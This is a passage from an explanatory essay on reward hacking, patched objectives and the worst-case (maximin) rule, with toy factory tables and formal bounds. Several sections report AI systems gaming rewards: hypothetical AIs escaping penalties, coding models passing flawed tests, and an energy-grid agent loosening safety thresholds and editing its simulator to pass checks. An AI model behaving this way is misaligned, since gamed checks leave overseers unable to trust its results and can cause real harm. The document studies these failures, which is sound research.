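# Does optimising for the worst plausible utility function stop an AI from finding the next loophole?

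## Why a patched objective invites the next-best loophole

Many artificial agents, whether they plan explicitly or learn by trial and error, pursue an objective, which is a function that scores every possible outcome. The agent chooses the available plan with the highest expected score, which game theorists call its best response. Designers cannot write down the true utility, the function that scores outcomes as they would want, so they use an objective written by hand or fitted to data in its place. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent scores well on the objective but badly on the true utility.

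When designers notice a bad plan, they usually patch the objective by adding a penalty or constraint that rules the plan out. The rest of the objective and the agent's search stay the same, so the agent often turns next to the most similar plan that the patch doesn't cover. Researchers in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what their designers intend) call this the nearest unblocked strategy. One proposed remedy, the worst-case rule, replaces the single patched objective with a list of utility functions that the designers might really hold. The agent then chooses the plan whose lowest score under any of them is highest. Judging this remedy requires knowing why patches fail and when they work.

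### The happiness example

Eliezer Yudkowsky gives the standard illustration in *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on Arbital, a website about mathematics and AI alignment. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. At first it organises files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage, so the programmers add computing power. The AI can now consider more plans, including giving people heroin. The programmers catch this in time and subtract 100 units of utility for any event in which the AI administers heroin. Giving people cocaine then becomes the highest-scoring plan. They penalise every drug on the official schedule of prohibited substances, and the AI considers inventing a drug that is not on the schedule. They extend the penalty to cover the AI forcing any psychoactive drug on anyone, and it plans to build a separate machine to do so, then to pay humans to do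 it, then to run an advertising campaign persuading people to take heroin voluntarily. After one more penalty, the AI goes back to helping with the garbage. All seems well until the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, and it then finds that it could alter human brains to make their own opiates.

Yudkowsky also describes the pattern in general form. In round *i*, the AI has a utility function *U<sub>i</sub>*, and the best plan it can reach, *X<sub>i</sub>*, is one the humans dislike. They add a penalty *P<sub>i</sub>*, producing a new function *U<sub>i+1</sub>*, and the AI settles on something that seems acceptable. When the set of conceivable plans next grows, *U<sub>i+1</sub>* has a new optimum, *X<sub>i+1</sub>*, which differs from *X<sub>i</sub>* by about as much as it takes to escape *P<sub>i</sub>*. The patch therefore passes any test the programmers run at the time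 but fails later, because the AI's options have changed while the objective has not.

The new optimum tends to resemble the old one. As Stuart Armstrong explains in *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, the agent attempted the banned behaviour because it scored highly, and whatever made it score highly is likely to be true of similar behaviours too.

Yudkowsky lists three preconditions for this problem. One is that the agent chooses actions for their consequences, or runs some other search that, when blocked at one point, can find a similar point that meets the same criterion. Another is that the domain is too rich for the designers to be sure they have described all the relevant neighbours of the bad plan. He contrasts this with tic-tac-toe, where one patch is enough. If an agent's utility function penalises playing in the centre, anyone can check the nine squares and confirm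 that no other square works strategically like the centre while escaping the definition of "centre".

The remaining precondition is that the designers have no complete specification of value for the domain. Chess has far too many positions to enumerate, but a programmer can state exactly which final positions count as a win, and so doesn't need an endless series of patches about what good play looks like. Without that exact criterion, the problem returns. Yudkowsky imagines an early, poor chess program that, for some strange reason, keeps throwing its queen onto the right edge of the board. If the programmer forbids that, the program may well throw the queen onto the left edge for the same reason.

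One objection is that an AI might not take a patch so literally. Armstrong's example is a cleaning robot that breaks a white vase, receives the patch "don't break any white vases", breaks a blue one, and so on through the colours. He suggests that the robot might learn what the first few patches have in common and stop breaking vases. A commenter under his post adds that a child whose grandfather shouts at him over a white vase does not conclude that he may break the rest of the stock. The robot might do the same, but only if it generalises as intended. Another commenter points out that learning favours the simplest rule that fits the examples, which helps when that rule is the intended one ("don't break vases") but hurts otherwise. For example, if humans give reward by pressing a button, the AI could learn the very simple rule that reward comes from the button.

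The other objection is that nobody would build such a thing. In the comments on the Arbital entry, a reader whom Yudkowsky addresses as Paul says that a system of the form "maximise X, minus some ad hoc penalties" looks "totally doomed", and that reasonable people will be exploring other designs. Yudkowsky thinks their real disagreement is over whether advanced agents will end up maximising anything at all over a rich space. But more recent practice shows that people do build systems by adding one patch at a time. *Kevin* (2025), a paper on training a language model to write code for graphics processors, describes how early, smaller models copied the reference solution they were supposed to improve on. The team switched to a more capable base model, which rewrote the easy operations but left the hard ones, the only ones worth improving, to the reference library. The team then set the reward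 to zero for any answer that used the library's functions. Cursor's *Real time RL for Composer*, on the training of a coding model already in use by customers, describes each attempted reward hack as essentially "a bug report".

### A factory with five plans

Suppose an agent runs a factory and must choose among five plans for its waste. The table gives each plan's effects as changes from the status quo, so doing nothing scores zero throughout. The true utility is output plus all the harms, which are negative numbers. Plan D also uses one unit of energy, but energy use doesn't affect the true utility or any objective in this example.

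| Plan | Output | River | Air | Groundwater | Energy used | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: dump waste in the river | 10 | −20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| B: burn it | 9 | 0 | −20 | 0 | 0 | −11 |
| C: inject it underground | 8 | 0 | 0 | −20 | 0 | −12 |
| D: treat it | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

Plan D is the only plan worth having under the true utility function. But the designer starts with the objective "output" and adds a penalty for each harm when they discover it.

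| Objective | N | A | B | C | D | Best response | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 0 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 4 | A | −10 |
| Output + river | 0 | −10 | 9 | 8 | 4 | B | −11 |
| Output + river + air | 0 | −10 | −11 | 8 | 4 | C | −12 |
| Output + river + air + groundwater | 0 | −10 | −11 | −12 | 4 | D | 4 |

The river penalty keeps the river clean, as the designer intended, but the true value falls from −10 to −11 because the agent gives up one unit of output to do the same amount of damage somewhere else. The true value falls again with the air penalty. Both falls depend on the numbers in this example, where all three harms are equal. With a milder air harm, the first patch would have been an improvement. After each of the first two patches, the designer would still have done better to switch the agent off.

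A heavier penalty on river harm would not have helped. Suppose the designer counts river harm at *w* times its true weight, so that A scores 10 − 20*w*. B outscores A whenever *w* exceeds 0.05, so the agent burns the waste whether *w* is 1 or 100.

The third patch ends the sequence only because the table has five rows, so the designer can check every plan and every harm. If the agent discovers another plan with an output above 4 and a harm the designer never thought to penalise, it will choose that plan over D.

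### Who moves first

In the factory, the designer first fixes an objective *f*, and the agent then picks its best response to *f* from the plans it can find. The designer gets the true utility of that response, so the right way to compare two objectives is to work out what the agent would do under each and score the results by the true utility. A designer who patches the objective skips this step. They see that the new objective scores the current plan badly and are satisfied, but this shows only that the agent will now do something else.

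The step is hard to carry out because the agent may have options that the designer has never seen. With the river penalty in place, a designer who has thought only of N, A and D expects the agent to choose D, with a value of 4. The agent's options also include burning, so it chooses B, with a value of −11. *CUDA-L1* (2025), another paper on training a model to speed up code for graphics processors, says that such exploits "cannot be anticipated prior to training". In its first training runs, 82 of 250 generated programs appeared faster than they were because they exploited a gap in the timing procedure. Outside users spotted one of the other exploits.

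Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, turn the two levels into a formal model. A designer with a true reward function gives the agent a proxy. Given the true reward, the proxy carries no further information about the environment the agent will face, whereas the agent knows that environment and picks the policy that maximises the proxy within it. They grant that a designer can typically patch any single failure once someone has found it. Their worry is that the possible failures are too many to exclude in advance, and they put a number on this by asking how many bits of information about the true reward a safe proxy must contain. In the simplest version of the model each outcome is either safe or unsafe, independently of the others, and the bound is

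bits ≥ (1/*p*) × [ *V* log₂(*V*/*q*) + (1 − *V*) log₂((1 − *V*)/(1 − *q*)) ]

where *q* is the share of outcomes that are safe, *V* is how often the designer insists that the agent end in a safe one, and *p* is the chance that any given outcome is attainable at all. The bracket measures how much the designer must convey to single out a safe outcome. The factor 1/*p* is there because a safe outcome may turn out to be out of reach, and the proxy then has to rank the alternatives correctly too.

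How alarming this is depends on the inputs. If one outcome in a hundred is safe, each is attainable one time in a million, and the designer wants safety half the time, the bracket comes to about 2.3 and the bound to 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes, which is a small data set. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for a coding agent whose outcomes are entire histories of prompts, data and logs. Specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and a sufficient contingency plan might list millions or billions of them. The theorem also assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about another. A second version lets outcomes fall into clusters with equal reward, but they argue that this need not shrink the bound much, since similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together. The model makes the "too rich to enumerate" precondition exact, but whether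 real tasks are that rich is an empirical question.

### Substitution in trained systems

A commenter on Armstrong's post recalls an early example of this pattern: Eurisko, Douglas Lenat's program that designed fleets for a naval wargame tournament around 1980. The directors changed the rules to stop one of its tricks, in which damaged warships swapped places with supply ships in the rear. By Lenat's account, the changes created more loopholes than they removed, including one that let a damaged ship sink itself so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

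*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of this kind from machine learning researchers. In one, from 2020, agents learned to play hide-and-seek in a simulated playground without boundaries, and the hiders discovered that they could pick up a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. For a while the agents developed the sort of strategies the researchers had hoped for. Then the seekers exploited a flaw in the simulated physics to ride on top of boxes, and the hiders exploited another to push ramps out through the boundary wall. In another case from the collection, the patch worked. An agent playing *Pokémon* earned reward for seeing new screens, and stood watching animated water and flowers instead of exploring. After its designer raised the threshold for what counted as new, the agent went off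 to explore the map. A single patch can therefore be enough even in a fairly rich domain. The preconditions make substitution something to expect, but they don't guarantee it.

Anecdotes like these cannot show how often patches fail, since people write down the surprising ones. Two experiments from June 2026 are more systematic. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built 72 simulated systems of rules. Some were modelled on real regulations, without the amendments that later closed known loopholes. A language model proposed plans and was rewarded for their simulated results. After each round of training, an automatic procedure turned every successful exploit into a new rule, and a plan that broke any of these rules received no reward. The researchers ran this cycle for 100 rounds in five of the systems, and the model was still finding new loopholes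 at the end. In the systems for drug patents and credit cards, later plans kept the mechanism of earlier ones and adapted to the wording of the new rules. The patches helped somewhat, since the best scores came early and later loopholes often earned less reward, much as the factory's agent slides from 10 to 9 to 8. Heavier penalties did little, as in the factory. When Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalty terms by up to 20, the model took longer to find its first loophole but still found most of the historical ones.

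The experiment used another language model to judge whether a plan exploited a known loophole, and its verdicts matched human ones in 93 of 100 test pairs. The patches are a more serious concern. The automatic procedure often wrote rules that targeted the visible form of an exploit but not its mechanism, so the experiment shows what happens to mediocre patches, and a good regulator might do better.

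*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) tested whether a model switches to another loophole when the others are closed. The researchers trained a 14-billion-parameter coding model on programming problems, rewarding it with an incomplete set of tests that had three known weaknesses, and kept a complete set aside to measure real success. After about 180 steps, some 40 per cent of the model's solutions were hacks, meaning they passed the flawed tests but failed the complete ones. The researchers then copied the model and trained the copies separately. In three of the copies, they closed two of the weaknesses and left a different one open each time, without telling the model. Sixty steps later, hacks through the open weakness made up 49 to 61 per cent of all solutions in these copies, and 85 to 91 per cent of all hacks. Since the copies started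 out identical and only the reward differed, the choice of which weaknesses to close must explain which one each copy exploited. Because the researchers deliberately left that weakness open, the experiment shows that a model can move to a remaining loophole, but doesn't test whether it can invent a new one.

They trained another copy on the complete tests, which is as close as an experiment comes to giving the agent the true utility. Hacking fell from 40 per cent to 6 per cent within 20 steps, and then to 3 per cent. When they restored the flawed tests after 80 steps, hacking climbed back to 25 per cent in only 22 more steps, compared with 164 the first time.

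## The worst-case rule and the argument that it leaves no cheap loophole

Beigi and colleagues could stop most of the hacking because they had held back a complete set of tests. Most designers have no equivalent for the tasks they care about, but they may still be able to write down several functions that could be the true utility, without deciding which one is right. Each of these functions is a utility hypothesis, and together they form the hypothesis set.

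Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, the agent picks the plan whose lowest expected utility across this set is highest. In symbols, it picks the policy π that maximises

min over *v* in *V* of E[ *v*(*X*) | π ]

where *V* is the hypothesis set, *X* is the outcome, and E[ *v*(*X*) | π ] is the average score that hypothesis *v* gives to the outcomes of π, weighted by how likely the agent thinks they are. A policy is a complete plan. It fixes what the agent will do after anything it might observe, and it may include rolling dice. The designer also shifts each hypothesis by a constant so that it gives an expected score of zero to the status quo baseline, which is what would happen if the agent did nothing.

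Suppose the factory's designer is sure that output matters and that one of the three harms matters, but doesn't know which. That makes three hypotheses. The table shows how each of the five plans scores under each hypothesis, along with the plan's lowest score and plain average.

| Plan | Output + river | Output + air | Output + groundwater | Lowest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
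| A: dump waste in the river | −10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 3.33 |
| B: burn it | 9 | −11 | 9 | −11 | 2.33 |
| C: inject it underground | 8 | 8 | −12 | −12 | 1.33 |
| D: treat it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Under the worst-case rule, the agent treats the waste straight away. When the designer added penalties one at a time, the agent dumped, burned and injected the waste before it started treating it.

An agent following the rule can still learn what the designer values. Suppose there are only the river and air hypotheses, and an inspector can report which harm matters, with 90% accuracy whichever it is. The agent could burn the waste if she reports that the river matters and dump it in the river if she reports that the air does. This policy's expected utility is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × (−10) = 7.1 if the river matters, and 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−11) = 7.9 if the air does. The lower of the two beats plan D's 4, so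 the agent follows the inspector's report. It needs to know how accurate she is, but not how likely it is that the river matters.

### Taking the minimum before or after averaging

The rule as defined averages over outcomes before taking the minimum, and this order matters when chance is involved. In the example with three hypotheses, if plan D is removed, A, B and C each have a negative lowest score, so an agent that has to settle on a single plan does nothing. But it could also roll a die and dump, burn or inject with a probability of one third each. If the river is what matters, the expected utility of rolling the die is (−10 + 9 + 8)/3, or 2.33. The other two hypotheses also give 2.33. The agent therefore prefers rolling the die to doing nothing, even though it would rather do nothing than choose any of the three plans directly.

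An agent with a single utility function never behaves like this, because it values a gamble at the average utility of the possible results. The preference is also unstable, because once the die has landed on dumping, the lowest score for going ahead is −10, and an agent free to reconsider would refuse. The rule therefore has to apply to a whole policy that the agent will stick to.

The alternative is to take the minimum before the expectation. For each outcome *x*, let *m*(*x*), the pointwise minimum, be the lowest score that any hypothesis gives to *x*. The agent then maximises the expected value of *m*. Every result of the die now has a bad score, so the die's expected value is (−10 − 11 − 12)/3 = −11 and the agent does nothing.

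The pointwise version is always at least as pessimistic:

E[ min over *v* of *v*(*X*) | π ] ≤ min over *v* of E[ *v*(*X*) | π ]

This is because *m*(*x*) is no higher than *v*(*x*) for every hypothesis *v* and every outcome *x*. The average of *m* is therefore no higher than the average of any *v*, including the one with the lowest average.

The pointwise version has a practical advantage because *m* is an ordinary reward function. A designer can compute it for each outcome and give it to any agent that can maximise a reward. The original rule is harder to implement, since the agent has to estimate a whole policy's expected score under each hypothesis separately before comparing the scores.

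Under the pointwise version, doing nothing may score below zero. Suppose that doing nothing leads to a wet year or a dry year with equal chance, and that one hypothesis scores these +1 and −1 while another scores them −1 and +1. Both hypotheses give doing nothing an expected score of zero, but the pointwise minimum is −1 in either kind of year. An agent maximising *m* would therefore choose a plan that scores −0.5 under both hypotheses over doing nothing, even though doing nothing has a higher expected score under both. This can't happen in the factory example, because doing nothing there has only one possible result.

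### Why the true value has a floor

The argument for the rule needs three premises. First, the hypothesis set must contain the true utility, a condition called coverage or realizability. Second, the baseline must be sound, meaning that zero represents what would happen without the agent and that the designers find that outcome acceptable. Third, the agent must correctly predict the consequences of its policies.

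Let *u* be the true utility, and let *g* be the lowest expected utility of the policy the agent chooses. Because *u* is one of the functions in the set, its expected value can't be lower than the lowest in the set, which is *g*. And *g* can't be negative, because the agent could have done nothing and scored zero under every hypothesis. So

E[ *u*(*X*) | chosen policy ] ≥ *g* ≥ 0

and that is the whole proof. (Under the pointwise version, the true utility likewise gets at least the expected value of *m*, although that figure can be negative.)

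The proof doesn't depend on how clever the agent is or how many plans it can think of. If it discovers new plans, the old ones are still available, so *g* either rises or stays the same. With a single patched objective, new plans also push the objective's score up, but the true utility can fall, as it did when the factory's agent discovered burning.

This is also why the argument rules out easy loopholes. An agent can get around a patch with a plan that the patch's wording doesn't cover, but to get around the worst-case rule it would need a plan that scores well under every hypothesis and badly under the true utility. With coverage, the true utility is one of the hypotheses, so no such plan exists. The designer doesn't have to foresee the bad plan, as long as the set includes the standard by which they would reject it.

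Coverage is slightly less demanding than it sounds. If the true utility is a weighted average of hypotheses in the set, the floor still holds, since an average of several numbers can't be lower than the lowest of them. A commenter on *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), a post by the alignment researcher Abram Demski, suggests an even weaker condition. The designers' actual preferences need not be in the set, as long as, for each plan those preferences would reject, some hypothesis in the set rejects it too. If "reject" means "score below zero", this is enough to keep the true utility from falling below zero, but not enough to keep it above *g*.

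The factory example shows the limits of the weaker condition. The factory's true utility counts all three harms, so it isn't among the three hypotheses in the table. The agent still chooses well, because river dumping, burning and injection each score below zero under one of them. But the die scores 2.33 under all three hypotheses, and its true value is −11. If treatment weren't available, the agent would roll it. Even if every bad plan scores below zero under some hypothesis, a bad mixture of those plans may therefore score above zero under all of them, unless the designer uses the pointwise minimum or adds the hypothesis that counts all three harms.

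The requirement that the agent predict correctly is harder to meet than it looks. If its estimates are never off by more than some amount *e*, the floor drops from *g* to *g* − *e*. But an agent that searches through many plans for the highest score will tend to find those whose scores are too high by mistake. Demski discusses this as a form of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops tracking a goal once people optimise for it. He favours calibrated learning, in which the agent notices that its estimates are off in a predictable direction and corrects them. In one example from the discussion, plans with estimated values above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average, so a calibrated learner would mark them down. This works for the sort of plan that the agent has tried often enough to learn from, but it does little for extreme plans of a kind it has rarely met, which a more capable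 agent is more likely to reach.

The agent must also know at least what the designers know. Suppose plan D is again unavailable and the agent has no idea which of three towns its factory is in. It adopts the policy of dumping in the first town, burning in the second and injecting in the third. Its uncertainty about the town now has the same effect as rolling the die, so the policy's expected score is 2.33 under every hypothesis. But the designers know they live in the first town, so they know the river will be polluted. If the river is what matters, they get −10.

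Even when all the premises hold, the floor applies only to expected value. A policy equally likely to yield 100 or −92 has an expected value of 4, the same as treating the waste, so the original rule ranks the two equally if every hypothesis agrees on those scores.

### What a weighted average fails to guarantee

An obvious way to use a list of hypotheses is to weight each one by its probability and maximise the average, known as a Bayesian mixture. Armstrong (2019), in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem*, proposes that this sort of uncertainty could solve the problem with patches. In his example, a robot crosses a grid to reach a flag and loses a point each turn. Its programmers add a penalty of 100 for running over a baby, so the robot goes round the baby and runs over the vases.

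Armstrong would have the robot treat the baby as one example of the things people don't want crushed, rather than add a penalty for vases. From some labelled examples, the robot infers that people value about one object in six, each a tenth as much as the baby. It then picks a nine-turn route over two unknown objects, with an expected reward of −9 − 10 × 2/6, or about −12.3. But the programmers may be overconfident. Suppose they first guess that one object in twelve matters, then revise this to one in nine and later to one in six, when in hindsight they would say one in three. A robot that detects the pattern can go directly to one in three, and it then risks only one object.

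This robot behaves much better than the one with the baby patch, but it still drives over two objects of unknown value because the odds are decent. If the hypothesis set allowed for any of the objects to be valuable, the worst-case rule would subtract the full ten points for each one the robot drove over.

Demski wrote his post partly in response. He first objects that a somewhat wrong function is supposed to be unsafe to optimise hard, and an average of several such functions is also somewhat wrong. He then asks how much weight the true utility function would need in the mixture to guarantee it any consideration, and his first-pass answer is more than half.

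Suppose every hypothesis scores plans from 0 to 1, and let *w* be the weight of the true one. One plan scores 1 on the true utility and 0 on all the others, and a second plan does the reverse. The first plan scores *w* under the mixture and the second scores 1 − *w*, so when *w* is below one half, the agent picks the second, which has the lowest possible true score. When *w* is above one half and some plan has a true score of 1, the plan the agent picks has a true score of at least (2*w* − 1)/*w*, which is a third when *w* is 0.6 and about 0.89 when *w* is 0.9. A designer with dozens of plausible hypotheses will rarely be able to give any of them more than half the weight.

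In the factory the threshold is lower, because the harm is larger than the gain. Dumping waste in the river has an average score of 10 − 20*w*, where *w* is the weight of the river hypothesis, and treatment scores 4. With equal weights the agent narrowly chooses treatment. If *w* is 0.1 and the other two hypotheses share the rest, dumping scores 8, so the agent dumps, and the designer gets −10 if the river hypothesis is true.

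As Demski puts it, a weight sets the rate at which the agent trades one hypothesis off against the others, not the share of resources each one gets. In a commenter's simplified example, an AI gives equal weight to the hypotheses that paperclips are good and that staples are good. It could make an object that works as both, but suppose this takes two and a half times as much metal. If turning all the metal into paperclips would score 1 on the paperclip hypothesis, the double-purpose object scores 0.4 on each hypothesis and averages 0.4. Making only paperclips averages 0.5, so the AI prefers that, even though it scores 0 if staples turn out to be the right answer. Splitting the metal evenly between paperclips and staples also averages 0.5, so the average gives the AI no reason to prefer the split. The worst-case rule favours the split because its lowest score is 0.5, compared with 0 for making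 only paperclips.

Demski grants that one half is a worst case, and a strong agent may not sacrifice the true utility in practice. Plausible hypotheses will have a lot in common because they all got their weight by fitting the same human judgments, so it may be hard to satisfy most of them while ruining one. The discussion under the post gives a reason to doubt that this overlap is enough. Hypotheses that fit the same feedback give similar scores to familiar plans but different scores to strange ones. An agent looking for the highest average therefore has a reason to search the strange plans, where it may find one that scores enormously well under most hypotheses. A few hypotheses will still give this plan a terrible score, but too few to bring its average down much.

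One participant expects a sensible AI to notice the disagreement and ask its overseers before continuing. That would help as long as the answers are informative. But asking takes time and effort, and the AI may eventually be left with hypotheses that it can't get evidence to distinguish. It will then optimise the remaining mixture as hard as it can.

Armstrong replies in the comments on Demski's post that the one-half figure is correct only if the true utility is roughly linear in resources. If it falls steeply once some key variable is lost, as many people suspect human values do, the agent can't compensate with moderate gains elsewhere. The factory example supports this. If the river harm is *h* instead of 20, dumping beats treatment only when *h* × *w* is below 6, so with a harm of 600 the agent chooses treatment whenever the river hypothesis has a weight above 0.01. Steep losses make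 the average behave more like a minimum, but this argument relies on an assumption about the true utility. Another commenter in the thread agrees that some extra assumption is needed but would rather not make one about resources.

He spells out the options in *Uncertainty versus fuzziness versus extrapolation desiderata*. Imagine running a hundred simulations in which a person hears about population ethics for the first time. In 45 they end up wanting to maximise total welfare, in 15 average welfare, and in 40 some compromise. One could round this to total welfare, or add up the three theories with weights of 45, 15 and 40. Or, if losing any one of them would be a disaster, one could combine them with a smooth minimum. A common formula for that is

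−(1/*k*) ln ( *w*₁e^(−*kv*₁) + *w*₂e^(−*kv*₂) + … )

where *v*₁, *v*₂ and so on are a plan's scores and the weights add up to 1. When *k* is close to zero this is the weighted average, and as *k* grows it approaches the lowest score. For river dumping with equal weights, it gives 3.33 when *k* is almost zero, −1.4 when *k* is 0.1 and −8.9 when *k* is 1, while treatment stays at 4 throughout. Designers can thus choose how close to the worst-case rule they want to be, although the floor belongs only to the strict minimum, and Armstrong has argued elsewhere that averaging does better.

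In an earlier post, *Robustness as a Path to AI Alignment*, Demski argues more generally that a mixture gives the designer no new formal guarantee, because it moves the problem from getting the utility function right to getting the weights right. An adversarial assumption does give one, because the agent has to do acceptably for all the hypotheses an opponent might pick. A commenter objects that describing the set of opponents is probably no easier than describing the set of utility functions to be uncertain over. This is fair for the worst-case rule, since the two sets are the same. But the designer still doesn't have to get the weights right, because the rule protects what matters under a hypothesis given 1 per cent probability just as well as under one given 60 per cent.

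### A floor is less than an unhackable objective

A stronger guarantee than a floor would be an objective on which the agent can never raise its score while making things worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, worked out when such objectives exist. They call two reward functions hackable if the functions rank some pair of policies in opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

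Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each with a true value of 1. An objective that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. An objective that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but only if the robot either cleans a room for certain or doesn't clean it at all. Suppose the robot can clean the kitchen every time and the attic with a probability of 0.9. This policy scores 0.9 on the objective and has a true value of 1.9. Cleaning only the attic scores 1 and has a true value of 1, so the objective ranks the worse policy higher.

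Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every environment with finitely many states and actions. Over all policies, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if one is trivial, giving every policy the same value, or both rank all the policies in the same order. A nontrivial objective that merely simplifies the true utility is therefore always hackable.

The argument is simplest if the agent may pick a policy at random at the start and then keep to it. If two non-trivial reward functions are unhackable, some policy is best by both and some policy is worst by both. Suppose the agent plays the best policy with probability p and the worst otherwise. For any other policy, one value of p makes this mixture equally good under the first function, and one value does so under the second. If the two values differed, a mixture with p halfway between them would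 be better than the policy under one function and worse under the other, which would make the pair hackable. So the two values must be the same for every policy, and the two functions rank all policies alike. The full theorem extends this to agents that choose at random afresh in each state. It also holds for policies that are all close to the best by the objective, so ignoring incompetent policies doesn't help.

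Non-trivial unhackable pairs do always exist for any finite list of policies that don't all behave alike, such as the factory's five plans without dice. Skalse and colleagues admit that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a pair as hackable if some policy scores very well on the true reward but poorly on the objective, even if training is unlikely to pass through that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to learn to solve climate change along the way and then unlearn it. They stress that a hackable pair won't necessarily be hacked.

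If each hypothesis is a reward function, taking the lowest reward in each situation gives another reward function, so the theorem still applies. Unless that function is trivial or ranks policies exactly as the true utility does, some change of policy will raise the worst-case score and lower the true value.

Two plans are enough to show this for the rule itself. Suppose there are two hypotheses, and the agent knows only one plan worth considering, which scores 3 under the first and 10 under the second. It then discovers a plan that scores 4 under both, and switches because the lowest score rises from 3 to 4. If the second hypothesis is true, the true value drops from 10 to 4, so the lowest score and the true value are a hackable pair by the definition of Skalse and colleagues. But no later discovery can bring the true value below 4, because the agent will only switch to a plan that scores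 at least 4 under both hypotheses.

### Every patch at once

To be sure of coverage, the factory's designer should add the hypothesis that counts all three harms, since that is the true utility. They might as well include every combination: output alone, output with any one harm, with any two, and with all three. This makes eight hypotheses, which differ only in the harms they count.

The lowest of the eight is easy to find. Every harm is zero or negative, so counting another harm never raises a plan's score. The hypothesis that counts all of them is therefore always the lowest, or tied for lowest:

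min over all combinations of (output + the harms counted) = output + river + air + groundwater

The right-hand side is the objective that the designer reached after the third patch, so in this setting the worst-case rule amounts to applying every listed patch at once. This reduces the sequence of patches that Arbital describes to a single step, and the designer avoids the losses of 10, 11 and 12 along the way. The rule also rules out the die, which scores −11 under the hypothesis that counts everything.

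That gain comes entirely from writing the list before the agent acts. Taking the minimum doesn't make the list longer, but it may make it better, because a hypothesis has to describe what people might value. Many patches only describe what an agent did, like the penalty on heroin in Yudkowsky's story, and no one's values consist of disapproving of heroin in particular. A designer who had to write down what was wrong with the heroin plan might have written a hypothesis that penalises altering people's brains without their consent, which would also have applied to cocaine.

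The worst-case rule stops being equivalent to patches when one hypothesis counts a change as good and another counts it as bad. Suppose the factory might warm or cool the river, some residents may prefer it warmer and others cooler, and the designer can't tell whose preference the true utility reflects. If *t* is the change in temperature, one hypothesis is output + *t* and the other is output − *t*. The lower of the two is always output minus the size of the change. The agent therefore has a reason to leave the temperature alone, even though neither hypothesis penalises all changes to the river. When every hypothesis counts a harm as bad, the rule adds no extra protection of this kind, and a fourth harm that appears in none of the eight hypotheses goes unpenalised, as it did under the patches.

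## Loopholes in what every hypothesis leaves out

The minimum that the worst-case rule guarantees depends on what the hypotheses cover. Suppose the factory's designer has never thought about groundwater and lists only two hypotheses, one that counts output and river harm and one that counts output and air harm.

| Plan | Output + river | Output + air | Lowest | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
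| N: do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A: dump waste in the river | −10 | 10 | −10 | −10 |
| B: burn it | 9 | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| C: inject it underground | 8 | 8 | 8 | −12 |
| D: treat it | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The agent injects the waste underground, which has a guaranteed score of 8 but a true value of −12, the lowest in the table. Adding a third hypothesis that counts both output and groundwater harm makes the agent return to treating the waste, which has a true value of 4.

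The designer can't use the guaranteed score to detect the omission, because that score is 8 with the incomplete set and only 4 with the better one. Adding a hypothesis can never raise a plan's lowest score, so a designer who compared sets by their guaranteed scores would tend to prefer sets that leave more out. Averaging the two hypotheses with equal weights also leads the agent to inject the waste, so the problem isn't specific to using the minimum.

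Marklund and colleagues describe a similar failure in a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid. Its reward depends on the number of outages and on whether its code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, triggered when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds to prevent the shutdowns, and edits the simulator so that its code still passes. If the designers had treated the two measures as separate hypotheses and scored each plan by the worse of the two, this plan would still have scored well, because it does well on both measures and neither includes the risk of a catastrophic blackout.

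### Why an omitted attribute runs down

In the factory, the plan with the omitted harm also happens to have a high output. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) explains why a capable agent will tend to find plans like this. In its model, the state of the world is a list of attributes that a person cares about, and more of each attribute is better. The attributes compete for limited resources, and each has a minimum value. The person gives a robot an objective that rises with some of the attributes but leaves out the others. The robot gradually changes the world, by any route, towards the highest score it can reach.

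Their first theorem is that if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute left out of its objective is at its minimum there. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes. That would increase its score, so the state couldn't be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove this for objectives that rise whenever any attribute they include rises. The lowest score among several hypotheses doesn't always do so, because raising one attribute won't help if the lowest-scoring hypothesis doesn't include it. But the argument extends to the worst-case rule, because the robot can spread the freed resources over all the included attributes, which raises every hypothesis's score and therefore the lowest one. Only an attribute that every hypothesis leaves out is at risk in this way.

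For example, suppose an agent divides 30 units of a resource among three uses. The true utility is ln *x* + ln *y* + ln *z*, where *x*, *y* and *z* are the amounts, so the best division is ten units each. The designer lists two hypotheses, ln *x* and ln *y*. The agent starts with most of the resource in the third use and moves it to the first two.

| *x* | *y* | *z* | Lowest score | True utility |
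|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 20 | 1.61 | 6.21 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 2.30 | 6.91 |
| 14 | 14 | 2 | 2.64 | 5.97 |
| 14.95 | 14.95 | 0.1 | 2.70 | 3.11 |
| 15 | 15 | 0 | 2.71 | no lower bound |

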